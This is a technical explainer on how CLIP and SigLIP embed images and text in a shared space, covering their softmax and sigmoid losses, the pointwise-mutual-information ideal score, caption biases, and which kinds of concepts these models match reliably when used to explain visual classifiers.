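# CLIP and SigLIP as shared image and text spaces for explaining visual recognition

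## How CLIP and SigLIP place images and text in one space

CLIP and SigLIP are each a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a text that fits it get similar lists. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and Google DeepMind followed with SigLIP in 2023. Engineers use both to search and classify images and to give language models an image input. Because any phrase can be compared with any image, researchers who study how vision systems reach their outputs can use the two models to find phrases that describe what a system has recognised.

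Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "kit fox" and a user wants to know, in words, what in the picture led to that label. It might have been the oversized ears, the tail, or only the sand. General knowledge about kit foxes is not enough to answer this. *What does a platypus look like?* (2022) includes sentences that a language model wrote about kit foxes. They mention large ears, a black-tipped tail, pale fur and a desert habitat, though some describe a reddish coat. Such sentences are a good source of candidate phrases, but the language model wrote them without access to the photograph. Each phrase must still be compared with the picture, and CLIP and SigLIP make it possible to do this with arithmetic.

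### Two encoders and a cosine

Each model has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. The image encoder maps a picture $I$ to a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder maps a string $T$ to a vector of the same length, roughly a thousand numbers in the current SigLIP models. The two networks run separately, so a user can embed a million photographs once and later compare a new phrase with all of them without running the image encoder again. Before the comparison, both vectors are scaled to length 1:

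$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}, \qquad \cos(I,T) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The shared space is the vector space that contains both vectors. Explanation methods derive their matching scores from the cosine between a picture and a phrase.

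CLIP and SigLIP learn to place a photograph of a fox near the word "fox" only through training on pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 500,000 search queries to help gather 400 million such pairs, and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Nobody marked where the fox is or listed its parts. Within a batch, training treats each picture and its own caption as a match and every other combination as a mismatch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, which introduced SigLIP, call the assumption that all other combinations are mismatches "noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two fox photographs, each caption may describe the other photograph well, but training still pushes each photograph away from the other's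 caption.

### The softmax loss and the sigmoid loss

The two models differ mainly in how they score a batch. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for the embeddings of the $i$-th picture and its caption, in a batch of $N$ pairs. CLIP minimises

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

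In a table of cosines with one row per picture and one column per caption, the left-hand fraction is the correct caption's share of its row, and the right-hand fraction is the correct picture's share of its column. People call the loss symmetric because it uses both. The number $t$ is a learned scale (the inverse of the temperature), and a larger $t$ turns small differences in cosine into large differences in share. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100.

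SigLIP drops the shares. It treats each of the $N^2$ cells in the table as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this caption belongs to this picture:

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatch, and $b$ is a learned bias. Training starts from $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. The sign of $b$ here follows the pseudocode of Zhai and colleagues. Their printed equation gives $b$ the opposite sign, which does not fit the starting value they report.

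The bias is there because mismatches vastly outnumber matches. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million mismatched combinations. Without the bias, a mismatch with a cosine of zero adds 0.69 to the loss, so the mismatched captions of a single picture would together add over 11,000 at the start of training. With the bias, each adds about 0.00005, for a total of less than 1. In a small test run by Zhai and colleagues, the model with the bias reached 63.0% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, against 62.0% for a model without one. Starting the bias at zero gave 61.7%, and combining that with a smaller initial scale gave 53.7%. The bias's starting value evidently matters more than its presence.

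A small example makes the difference between the losses visible. Suppose a batch holds three photographs with their captions, and the encoders give these cosines (invented, round numbers):

| | "a kit fox" | "a red fox" | "a sailing boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a kit fox | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a red fox | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a boat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With $t = 10$ in both losses and $b = -10$ in the sigmoid, the nine cells come out as follows.

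| Photo | Caption | Cosine | Share of row | Share of column | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kit fox | "a kit fox" | 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.952 | 0.119 |
| kit fox | "a red fox" | 0.6 | 0.119 | 0.268 | 0.018 |
| kit fox | "a sailing boat" | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | < 0.001 |
| red fox | "a kit fox" | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| red fox | "a red fox" | 0.7 | 0.879 | 0.730 | 0.047 |
| red fox | "a sailing boat" | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | < 0.001 |
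| boat | "a kit fox" | 0.0 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| boat | "a red fox" | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| boat | "a sailing boat" | 0.6 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.018 |

Two of these cells have the same cosine, 0.6: the boat with its own caption, and the kit fox with the red fox's caption. Under the softmax, the boat's caption gets 99% of the probability in its row because nothing else in the batch resembles a boat. The red fox caption gets only 12% in the kit fox's row because another caption there matches better. The sigmoid gives both cells 0.018. Only changing the embeddings would separate them, since any choice of $t$ and $b$ gives equal cosines equal values.

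The same dependence appears if the batch changes. If a photograph of a school bus and its caption replace the red fox pair, and the new caption has a cosine of 0.1 with the kit fox photograph, the kit fox caption's share of its row rises from 0.880 to 0.998. The kit fox photograph and its caption have not changed, and their sigmoid value stays at 0.119.

The softmax loss is 0.107 and the sigmoid loss is 3.07, but the two totals are not comparable. The three matching pairs account for nearly all of the sigmoid loss, and the six mismatches add less than 0.01. A bias of −10, which suits a batch with thousands of mismatches per picture, is far too strong here because each picture has only two.

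According to *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025), the sigmoid loss approaches zero only if one cut-off separates all matches from all mismatches, whereas a softmax loss over rows can approach zero with a different cut-off for each image. CLIP's training therefore gives little reason to think that a cosine of 0.3 means as good a match for one photograph as for another. SigLIP's training encourages scores that are comparable across images, though on real ImageNet photographs Bangachev and colleagues found that the separation was only nearly complete.

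Zhai and colleagues changed the loss to save memory. A softmax needs the sum over a whole row or column before it can score any cell, while a computer can calculate the sigmoid loss in small blocks and add up the results. They found that the sigmoid did clearly better with batches under about 16,000 pairs. The softmax caught up at larger sizes, and both levelled off at around 32,000 in most of their tests. The two losses therefore produce models of similar quality when the batch is large, so the loss alone doesn't justify using SigLIP as an explainer.

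The current version, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two encoders and the sigmoid loss. It adds captioning and two kinds of training on images alone, and it draws on a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages.

### Zero-shot classification and prompt templates

After training, the text encoder can produce a classifier for any list of classes. The user embeds each class name and the photograph, then picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The user can add a class, such as "kit fox", by typing its name. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier, with each class embedding serving as the weight vector for its class. Their best model reached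 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

With CLIP, a softmax over the candidate names turns the cosines into probabilities. For SigLIP, *BiCLIP* (2026) describes a softmax over the classes as the usual choice even though the training loss was a sigmoid, while the example code in Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation applies the sigmoid to each label separately. The bias cancels out in the softmax because it multiplies every term by the same factor $e^b$. The same label scores highest with either method, but readers should interpret the scores differently.

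In Moghrua's discussion thread *Very flat output?*, one user gave SigLIP a product photograph with the labels dog, cat, bird and fish. "A cat" scored 0.00004, and the other labels scored lower. A maintainer then tried "a catfood box" and got 0.351. A softmax over dog, cat and beignet gave "a cat" 0.98, which is correct as a comparison among those three labels but misleading as a description of the photograph. An explanation that chooses its words from a fixed list can mislead in the same way when the right word is not on the list.

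The wording of the label matters too. Web captions are seldom a single word, and single words are often ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. This ambiguity also affects language models. *What does a platypus look like?* asked one about the ImageNet class "bubble" and got some sentences about soap film and others about inflated asset prices. The common remedy is to insert the class name into a prompt template such as "A photo of a {label}." On ImageNet, this template alone raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. Both networks stayed the same, so part of any matching score depends on the phrasing rather than the picture.

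Combining frames simply means averaging their embeddings. For a phrase $c$ and a set $P$ of templates, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines the vector of the phrase as

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} g\big(p(c)\big)$$

where $p(c)$ is the template with the phrase filled in.

### What an explanation borrows from the shared space

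In that formula, $c$ can also be a phrase that doesn't name a class, such as "large ears", "pale fur" or "desert". $\mathbf{v}_c$ is then a concept vector, a direction in the shared space that stands for something a short phrase can describe. Explanation methods use the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP to turn any phrase into a vector that can be compared with image vectors, without first collecting labelled pictures of the concept. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) made a vector for "red food" from text alone and ranked ImageNet photographs by their similarity to it. American lobster was among the top classes, and within that class the uncooked lobsters ranked last.

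The older way to get a concept vector starts from pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To get one for "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network under study, and records the activations at some layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images per concept. Gathering that many is easy for one concept but harder for each concept in a vocabulary of several thousand.

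A concept activation vector takes more work to obtain, but it lies inside the network under study, so the analyst can shift the activations along it and measure how the output for "zebra" changes. A vector from CLIP's text encoder lies in CLIP's space. If the vector for "large ears" matches the kit fox photograph well, that is evidence that the photograph shows large ears, but not that the classifier used them. Either kind of vector can also fail to represent a real concept. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images yields a concept activation vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose results are unstable. A text encoder likewise returns a vector for every string, even if its training captions taught it nothing about how that thing looks, and nothing in the vector indicates whether they did.

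Researchers use the shared space in three ways. The first is to explain another model, the target model, as in the kit fox case. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name individual neurons of a vision network. For each neuron, they search 20,000 common English words for the one whose matching scores over a set of images best follow the neuron's activity. An earlier method, Network Dissection, needed images with pixels labelled by people for every concept. For single predictions, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) learns a linear map from a classifier's features into CLIP's space and ranks candidate phrases there by cosine similarity. The second use is to explain CLIP itself. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites image embeddings as short weighted lists of concepts, which for ImageNet's Dalmatians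 consist of dog words and black and white spots. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) names the most active concepts behind individual zero-shot predictions. The third use is to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that bases its predictions on concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds one on CLIP's two encoders. In the simpler version of Moayeri and colleagues, the model computes the similarity of a picture to each concept vector and passes only those numbers to a linear layer that predicts the class, so a user can work out how much "large ears" contributed to "kit fox".

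## What the training objective lets a model name

A vector for "large ears" is useful only if the model learned during training what large ears look like, and what it can learn from captions depends on the loss. Each loss has an ideal solution, the set of scores that a model with unlimited data and capacity would reach. For CLIP and SigLIP, these scores measure nearly the same quantity: how much more likely a caption becomes once the picture is known. Deriving this quantity shows which phrases can get a high matching score, and on which pictures.

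### The ideal score

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing picture $x$ together with caption $y$ from the training collection. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of drawing that caption with any picture at all, and $p(y\mid x)$ its probability given the picture. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two is

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

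It is 0 when the picture does not change how likely the caption is, and positive when the picture makes the caption more likely. The logarithms are natural.

For CLIP, take one picture $x$ and the $N$ captions in its batch. One of them, at an unknown position, belongs to the picture and so follows $p(y\mid x)$. The others belong to unrelated pictures and follow $p(y)$. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that caption $j$ is the right one:

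$$P(j) = \frac{p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(y_l)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k\mid x)\prod_{l\neq k}p(y_l)} = \frac{p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k\mid x)/p(y_k)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $p(y_l)$ turns the first fraction into the second. CLIP estimates the same probability with its softmax share, $e^{s(x,y_j)}/\sum_k e^{s(x,y_k)}$, where $s(x,y)$ is the cosine multiplied by the scale $t$. The loss is lowest on average when the estimate equals the true probability. The two fractions agree in every batch only if $e^{s(x,y)}$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, which means that

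$$s(x,y) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + a(x)$$

The term $a(x)$ can differ between pictures because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves each share in that row unchanged. The same argument applied to the column half of the loss gives a term $c(y)$ that can differ only between captions. Both halves can be minimized at once only if $a$ and $c$ are the same constant, so the ideal CLIP score is the PMI plus that constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates this result from earlier work.

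SigLIP's case is shorter. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, treat each picture as coming with one true caption and $\nu = N-1$ false ones, so the odds of a true pair are 1 to $\nu$ before anyone looks at the content. Given the content, the probability of a true pair is

$$P(\text{match}\mid x,y) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+\nu\,p(y)}$$

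SigLIP estimates this with $\sigma(t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}+b)$. Setting the two equal and solving for the logit, the number inside the sigmoid, gives

$$t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}+b = \text{PMI}(x,y)-\log\nu$$

The shift is the logarithm of the prior odds. For a batch of 16,384 pairs $\log\nu$ is 9.7, and for 32,768 it is 10.4. Zhai and colleagues therefore started the bias $b$ at −10, so that training would begin close to the prior. If $b$ stays near $-\log\nu$, the scaled cosine represents the PMI alone.

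Real models can only approximate this ideal. The PMIs of many pictures and captions form a table with one row per picture and one column per caption. Uesaka and colleagues point out that if each embedding has $d$ numbers, the table of dot products plus a constant has rank at most $d+1$, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same $d+1$ rows. SigLIP 2 uses about a thousand numbers per vector for about ten billion training pairs, so unless the true table is very simple, the model has to approximate it. One obvious way is to represent visual differences less precisely when captions seldom record them.

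The derivation also assumes unlimited fresh data, in which one caption can suit many pictures. Bangachev and colleagues describe a single cut-off for a different setting, a fixed list of pairs in which each caption has exactly one right picture. Because the right picture is never uncertain there, scores can bring the sigmoid loss to zero without equalling the PMI. This difference in assumptions also explains why CLIP's cut-offs could vary by picture in their analysis of a loss over rows, while the two-sided loss on unlimited data has a single constant.

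Uchiyama and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how closely training reaches the ideal solution. They trained small networks on artificial data so that they could calculate the true ratios, using 8 or 16 labels as captions and random points around each label's centre as images. The CLIP loss recovered the ratios almost perfectly in all ten settings, explaining over 99% of their variation, while the SigLIP loss explained between 9% and 99%. Two losses can evidently share an ideal solution without bringing networks equally close to it, but networks this small are weak evidence about the released SigLIP models.

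### Two words in 10,000 captions

The formula applies to whole captions, but we need individual words for an explanation. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 captioned images, and let each word represent all the captions that contain it. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Captions with the word | Group of images | Captions with the word in the group | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | rocky coasts | 50 of 500 (10%) | 5 | 1.61 |
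| nose | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | portraits | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 1 | 0 |

A rocky coast makes the word "lighthouse" five times as likely, so an encoder that detects only "rocky coast" should raise the score for "lighthouse" on every such photograph, including those without a lighthouse. CLIP's learned scale ends near 100, so a ratio of 5 raises the cosine similarity by only 0.016.

How far a model goes wrong here depends on what else it can detect in the image. Suppose 40 of the 500 coast photographs show a lighthouse and all 40 captions name it, while ten of the other 460 captions mention a lighthouse outside the frame. An encoder that perfectly separated photographs with a lighthouse from those without would give the first group a ratio of 50 and the second a ratio of about 1.1. If it could not separate them, it would give all 500 a ratio of 5. A trained encoder presumably falls between these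 cases, depending on how large and clear the lighthouse usually is.

The word "nose" fails in the opposite direction, because it can score low on an image that shows a nose. Every portrait shows one, but portrait captions describe the sitter and mention "nose" no more often than other captions do. Training therefore gives the model no reason to raise the score for "nose" on a portrait, even when the encoder clearly registers the nose, so a low matching score is poor evidence that something is absent from the image.

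### What a phrase needs in order to score well

The most basic requirement is that people mention the concept in captions. If a word never occurs in the captions, its frequency is zero both overall and for any given picture, so the ratio of the two is undefined and the loss does not directly constrain the word's vector. The text encoder may still build a sensible vector from familiar parts. For "black-tipped tail", it can draw on captions about black things and captions about tails, even if no caption of a kit fox contained the phrase.

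Writers tend to leave out whatever a reader would take for granted, and linguists call the resulting distortion reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) names it as a key reason vision-language models struggle with some kinds of reasoning that people find basic, and presents scaling curves as evidence that larger models and more data do not remove the problem. The paper acknowledges that these curves could break down at much larger scales. Instructing annotators to include the missing kinds of information showed promise in its experiments, but the project lacked the resources to generate training data this way at scale.

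A phrase must also be more common in captions of some images than of others, however often it appears overall. A word such as "photo" might occur in a third of all captions, but if it occurs equally often whatever the picture shows, its ratio is 1 for every image. Uchiyama and colleagues estimate how well a text distinguishes images by averaging its PMI over the images that go with it, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of images that fit the text and the distribution of images in general. Among MS COCO captions, texts about particular street signs, including one that read "Bacchanalia", reached 8.5. Notes from annotators whose image had failed to load had the lowest values, around 1.7.

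Dividing by overall frequency also favours specific names. Suppose "fox" appears in 80% of the captions for photographs like the kit fox one and in 0.5% of all captions, while "kit fox" appears in 40% and 0.01%. The ratios are 160 and 4,000, so "kit fox" gets the higher ideal score even though a caption for such a photograph is only half as likely to contain it. Ranking names by matching score is therefore different from ranking them by probability. When Uesaka and colleagues build a classifier from text embeddings, they add back the logarithm of each class's frequency.

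As the lighthouse shows, a model may still give a high score to an absent concept because things that usually appear with it are present. This error is called a concept hallucination. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how co-occurrence affects recognition, using synthetic images that pair an ImageNet object with an accessory object. For each pair, it used CLIP's training captions to calculate the PMI between the two words, which measures how strongly they go together. This differs from the PMI between picture and caption derived above. Zero-shot accuracy rose almost linearly with the word PMI (r = 0.97), with a gap of 14% between unusual and usual pairs. With PMI averaged over all the concepts in each image's caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap 18%. Larger models did little better on the unusual pairs.

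*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports a result more favourable to CLIP. It tested retrieval with real images whose combinations of objects were missing from the training data. How often the individual objects appeared in the training data predicted performance on the new combinations, and the paper concludes from this that CLIP learns object classes independently of one another. The two findings are compatible if CLIP learns a separate notion of each object but its scores still shift with the surroundings. That shift is a problem for explaining a classifier, because explanations matter most for unusual pictures, and CLIP is more likely to misname an object in unusual surroundings.

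### Information imbalance and object bias

An image nearly always contains more than its caption mentions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance and argue that it shapes what the image encoder learns. The encoder has to produce a vector close to the caption's from the image alone. Some writers mention details such as the colour of the car or the weather and others don't, so the encoder matches captions best by devoting most of the vector to what writers usually mention, which in ordinary captions is the main object.

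To measure the result, they compare how much a shared object and a shared attribute each contribute to the similarity of two images:

$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(\text{sim}_o^{+}-\text{sim}_o^{-}\right)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(\text{sim}_a^{+}-\text{sim}_a^{-}\right)$$

Here $O$ is a set of objects and $A$ a set of attributes. $\text{sim}_o^{+}$ is the average cosine similarity between images that both show object $o$, $\text{sim}_o^{-}$ is the average between images with different objects, and the attribute terms are defined the same way. A positive value means that objects affect similarity more than attributes do. Most of the 98 models examined, including CLIP and SigLIP models, had positive values, and models trained on larger collections had smaller values.

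Attribute words outnumber object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, so the bias towards objects is not explained by object words being more common. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it instead to how reliably a word appears in the caption when the thing it names is in the picture. To test this, they trained five models on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, with captions such as "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". The models differed only in which factor every caption had to include, and the other factors were included by chance. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always included, so a model whose captions always gave the colour organised its images by colour. The bias therefore does not seem to require anything specific to objects.

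The ideal score alone would not predict this. Suppose a fifth of the digits are blue. If every caption gives the colour, "blue" appears in 20% of all captions and 100% of those for blue digits, a ratio of 5. If only one caption in five gives the colour, those figures fall to 4% and 20%, but the ratio is still 5. Knowing the colour then helps to pick out the right caption for only one picture in five, so an encoder with limited capacity gains less by recording it. The bias appears to come from patchy captions combined with limited capacity. The PMI sets the target score, and how reliably captions mention an attribute determines how much capacity goes towards reaching it.

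A second set of experiments included the digit in every caption and varied the number of attributes. Captions with more attributes reduced the object bias and improved the models' performance. They also shrank the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the shared space, and training on complete captions could close it. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as expected from the argument, because the text encoder receives the caption as input and does not have to infer its contents.

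The same researchers then trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of 12 million real image-caption pairs. One model saw full captions, one saw captions with half the text removed, and one saw captions with three quarters removed. The gap was smallest with full captions. Full captions also gave clearly better retrieval than half captions, although the two models ended training with nearly the same validation loss. The digit experiment is still the cleaner test of object bias, because the researchers controlled everything its captions could leave out.

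Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute recognition across the 98 models, so a low object bias is not a sign that a model names attributes well. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better, whatever their bias.

### How much the number of captions matters

A word's overall frequency cancels out of the ideal score, so a rare word can have as high a PMI as a common one. Frequency still matters in practice because a model has to estimate the ratio from examples, and a rare word has few. Two studies from 2024 reach different conclusions about how large this effect is.

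Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five training collections. They searched the captions for each concept's words, ran an image tagger over the pictures, and counted the pairs in which both found the concept. Checking both mattered because in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, the picture and caption had none of the concepts in common. They compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Average accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor, for instance from a thousand to ten thousand and then to a hundred thousand.

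Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequent concepts do well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. When they removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair collection, accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. They then built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the most capable models.

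Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, examined 41 public CLIP models and found only a weak correlation between a class's frequency in the training data and the model's accuracy on it, much weaker than in classifiers trained on labels. In YFCC-15M, the training set for one model, a search found fewer than ten matching captions out of 15 million for each of 29 ImageNet classes, yet the model recognised 12 of those classes at least half the time. The search found no captions for the Kuvasz, a white sheepdog, but the model's accuracy on it was 48%. The researchers acknowledge that the search may have missed some captions, but it probably did not miss thousands.

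| | Udandarao and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 4,029, from 27 test sets | the 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| An occurrence is | a word in the caption and the concept in the image | a class name or synonym in the caption |
| Training collections | 3 million to 400 million pairs | 12 million to 2.5 billion pairs |
| Comparison | average accuracy of concepts with similar frequency | rank correlation across single classes |
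| Finding | steady rise with the logarithm of frequency | weak correlation |

The disagreement is probably due in large part to how the results were averaged. Averaging over concepts of similar frequency removes the scatter within each group and leaves the trend, whereas a correlation across individual classes keeps the scatter. When Wen and colleagues grouped their classes by frequency, the rare ones performed worse on average, but they varied widely and many did well. The choice of concepts also matters, since they found a stronger link between frequency and performance on sets of bird species, flowers and satellite images than on ImageNet. The link also weakened as the training collections grew, and theirs included larger ones.

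Some of the scatter comes from similarity between classes rather than from counts. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no number of captions will teach a model to tell them apart. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on at least 400 million pairs failed mainly by confusing a class with its nearest neighbours. A model may fail on a common class that closely resembles another, even after many examples, yet need only a few to learn a rare class that looks distinctive.

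They also traced part of CLIP's robustness to its batches. A batch contains captions for only some classes, so a rare class often doesn't compete with most of the common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the class list at each step, its predictions also became less biased towards common classes. An already trained text encoder also helped. A CLIP model trained from scratch on 450,000 pairs, with nearly all examples of the rare classes removed, failed on those classes. A model trained on the same pairs with a frozen text encoder from an already trained CLIP did far better. That text encoder had learned from OpenAI's much larger collection, so the names were new only to the image encoder.

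Phrase frequency is useful for judging the overall risk of bad vectors in a vocabulary chosen for an explanation. A list full of rare bird names will contain more bad vectors than a list of household objects, but the count for a single phrase is a poor guide to whether its vector is bad.

### What fuller captions and added losses change

If captions limit what a model can name, better captions should help, and the experiments with digits and with shortened captions suggest that they do. Wen and colleagues found further evidence using ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. They trained CLIP models on captions that included varying amounts of the title, description and tags, and compared them with models trained on template sentences containing little but the class name. Richer text raised accuracy and weakened the link between class frequency and accuracy. The sparsest natural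 text did about as well as the templates.

Rewriting captions with a language model, or generating new ones from the images, could bring the same benefit without human labour. In the invented collection above, suppose a captioning system adds "nose" to half of the 2,000 portraits. The word is now in 1,016 captions, and its ratio for portraits rises from 1 to 4.9, which makes it usable. But the text has to be true of the picture, and Schrodi and colleagues note that enriching captions can introduce hallucinations, which their own method of shortening real captions avoids. A system that writes "nose" because portraits usually have one would teach the model to associate the word with portraits, whether or not a nose is visible.

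SigLIP 2's matching score still comes from the sigmoid loss, so the PMI remains its ideal. The added captioning loss and image-only training can alter what the image encoder records, and so how closely the score approaches that ideal. A captioning loss trains a model to predict the text from the picture, and its target is

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(y)$$

A captioning objective does not divide by overall frequency, but it depends on the same captions. If only 0.2% of portrait captions contain "nose", an ideal captioner will write the word for 0.2% of portraits. Training on images alone can make the encoder keep visual detail that no caption mentions, but it doesn't link that detail to a word. A classifier trained on the image embeddings might therefore find the nose even when comparing those embeddings with the text vector for "nose" fails.

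Longer captions also do little to help a model distinguish things that usually appear together. If a captioning system lists the nose, eyes and mouth in the same thousand portraits, all three words have nearly the same ratio for portraits. A model could then do well in training by learning that each word means "portrait", and it would give "nose" a high score on a photograph of someone whose nose is covered by a scarf. To learn that "nose" refers to the nose itself, the model needs captions that mention the nose when it is visible and omit it when it is covered.

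## Which kinds of concept are matched well and badly

An explanation draws its words from a list chosen beforehand, and some kinds of word match images much more reliably than others. Names of whole objects are the most reliable. Colours work well when the picture has one main object. Materials are less reliable, and parts, counts and positions are worse still. Phrases that depend on which adjective goes with which noun can even score higher when false than when true.

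### Whole objects and scenes

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares objects, colours and numbers in a single test. It changes one detail of an image's caption and counts how often the true caption gets a higher matching score than the altered one. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP ViT-B/16, a fairly small version of CLIP, scored 95% when the altered detail was an object, 83% when it was a colour and 66% when it was a number.

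Two SigLIP models in the same test scored between 46% and 49% on all three, and a SigLIP 2 model fell to 12% on the most drastic alterations, which ought to be the easiest to reject. These figures are hard to believe, because *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports scores of up to 86.7% for SigLIP ViT-B/16 on altered captions, and a model that couldn't tell a right object name from a wrong one would fail at zero-shot classification. A mistake in preparing the text is a more likely cause. For example, SigLIP's text encoder needs its input padded to a fixed length, and leaving out the padding can ruin the scores.

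CLIP matches some concrete nouns badly. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 CLIP models on images that blind and low-vision people had recorded of their own belongings. Choosing from 20 names, the models were right 58.9% of the time for everyday objects and 41.8% for objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, accuracy fell to 50.9% and 25.8%. Captions in three large public collections mention the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones.

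An image can also match an object's name because it contains the object's usual colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested an early CLIP model on ordinary fruit photographs and on recoloured versions. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.3%, and the model's prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon". If "lemon" appears in an explanation, the picture may contain a lemon or just something yellow with roughly the same shape.

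There is less evidence about scenes. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) lists a classifier based on CLIP ViT-B/16 that reaches 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet but 40.3% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. Much of the drop probably comes from the labels, because scene categories overlap. The accuracy of a standard network trained on each dataset's own labels also falls, from 76.1% to 54.8%. A broad word such as "desert" is therefore a better choice than you would expect from the 40.3%.

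### Colours, materials and shapes

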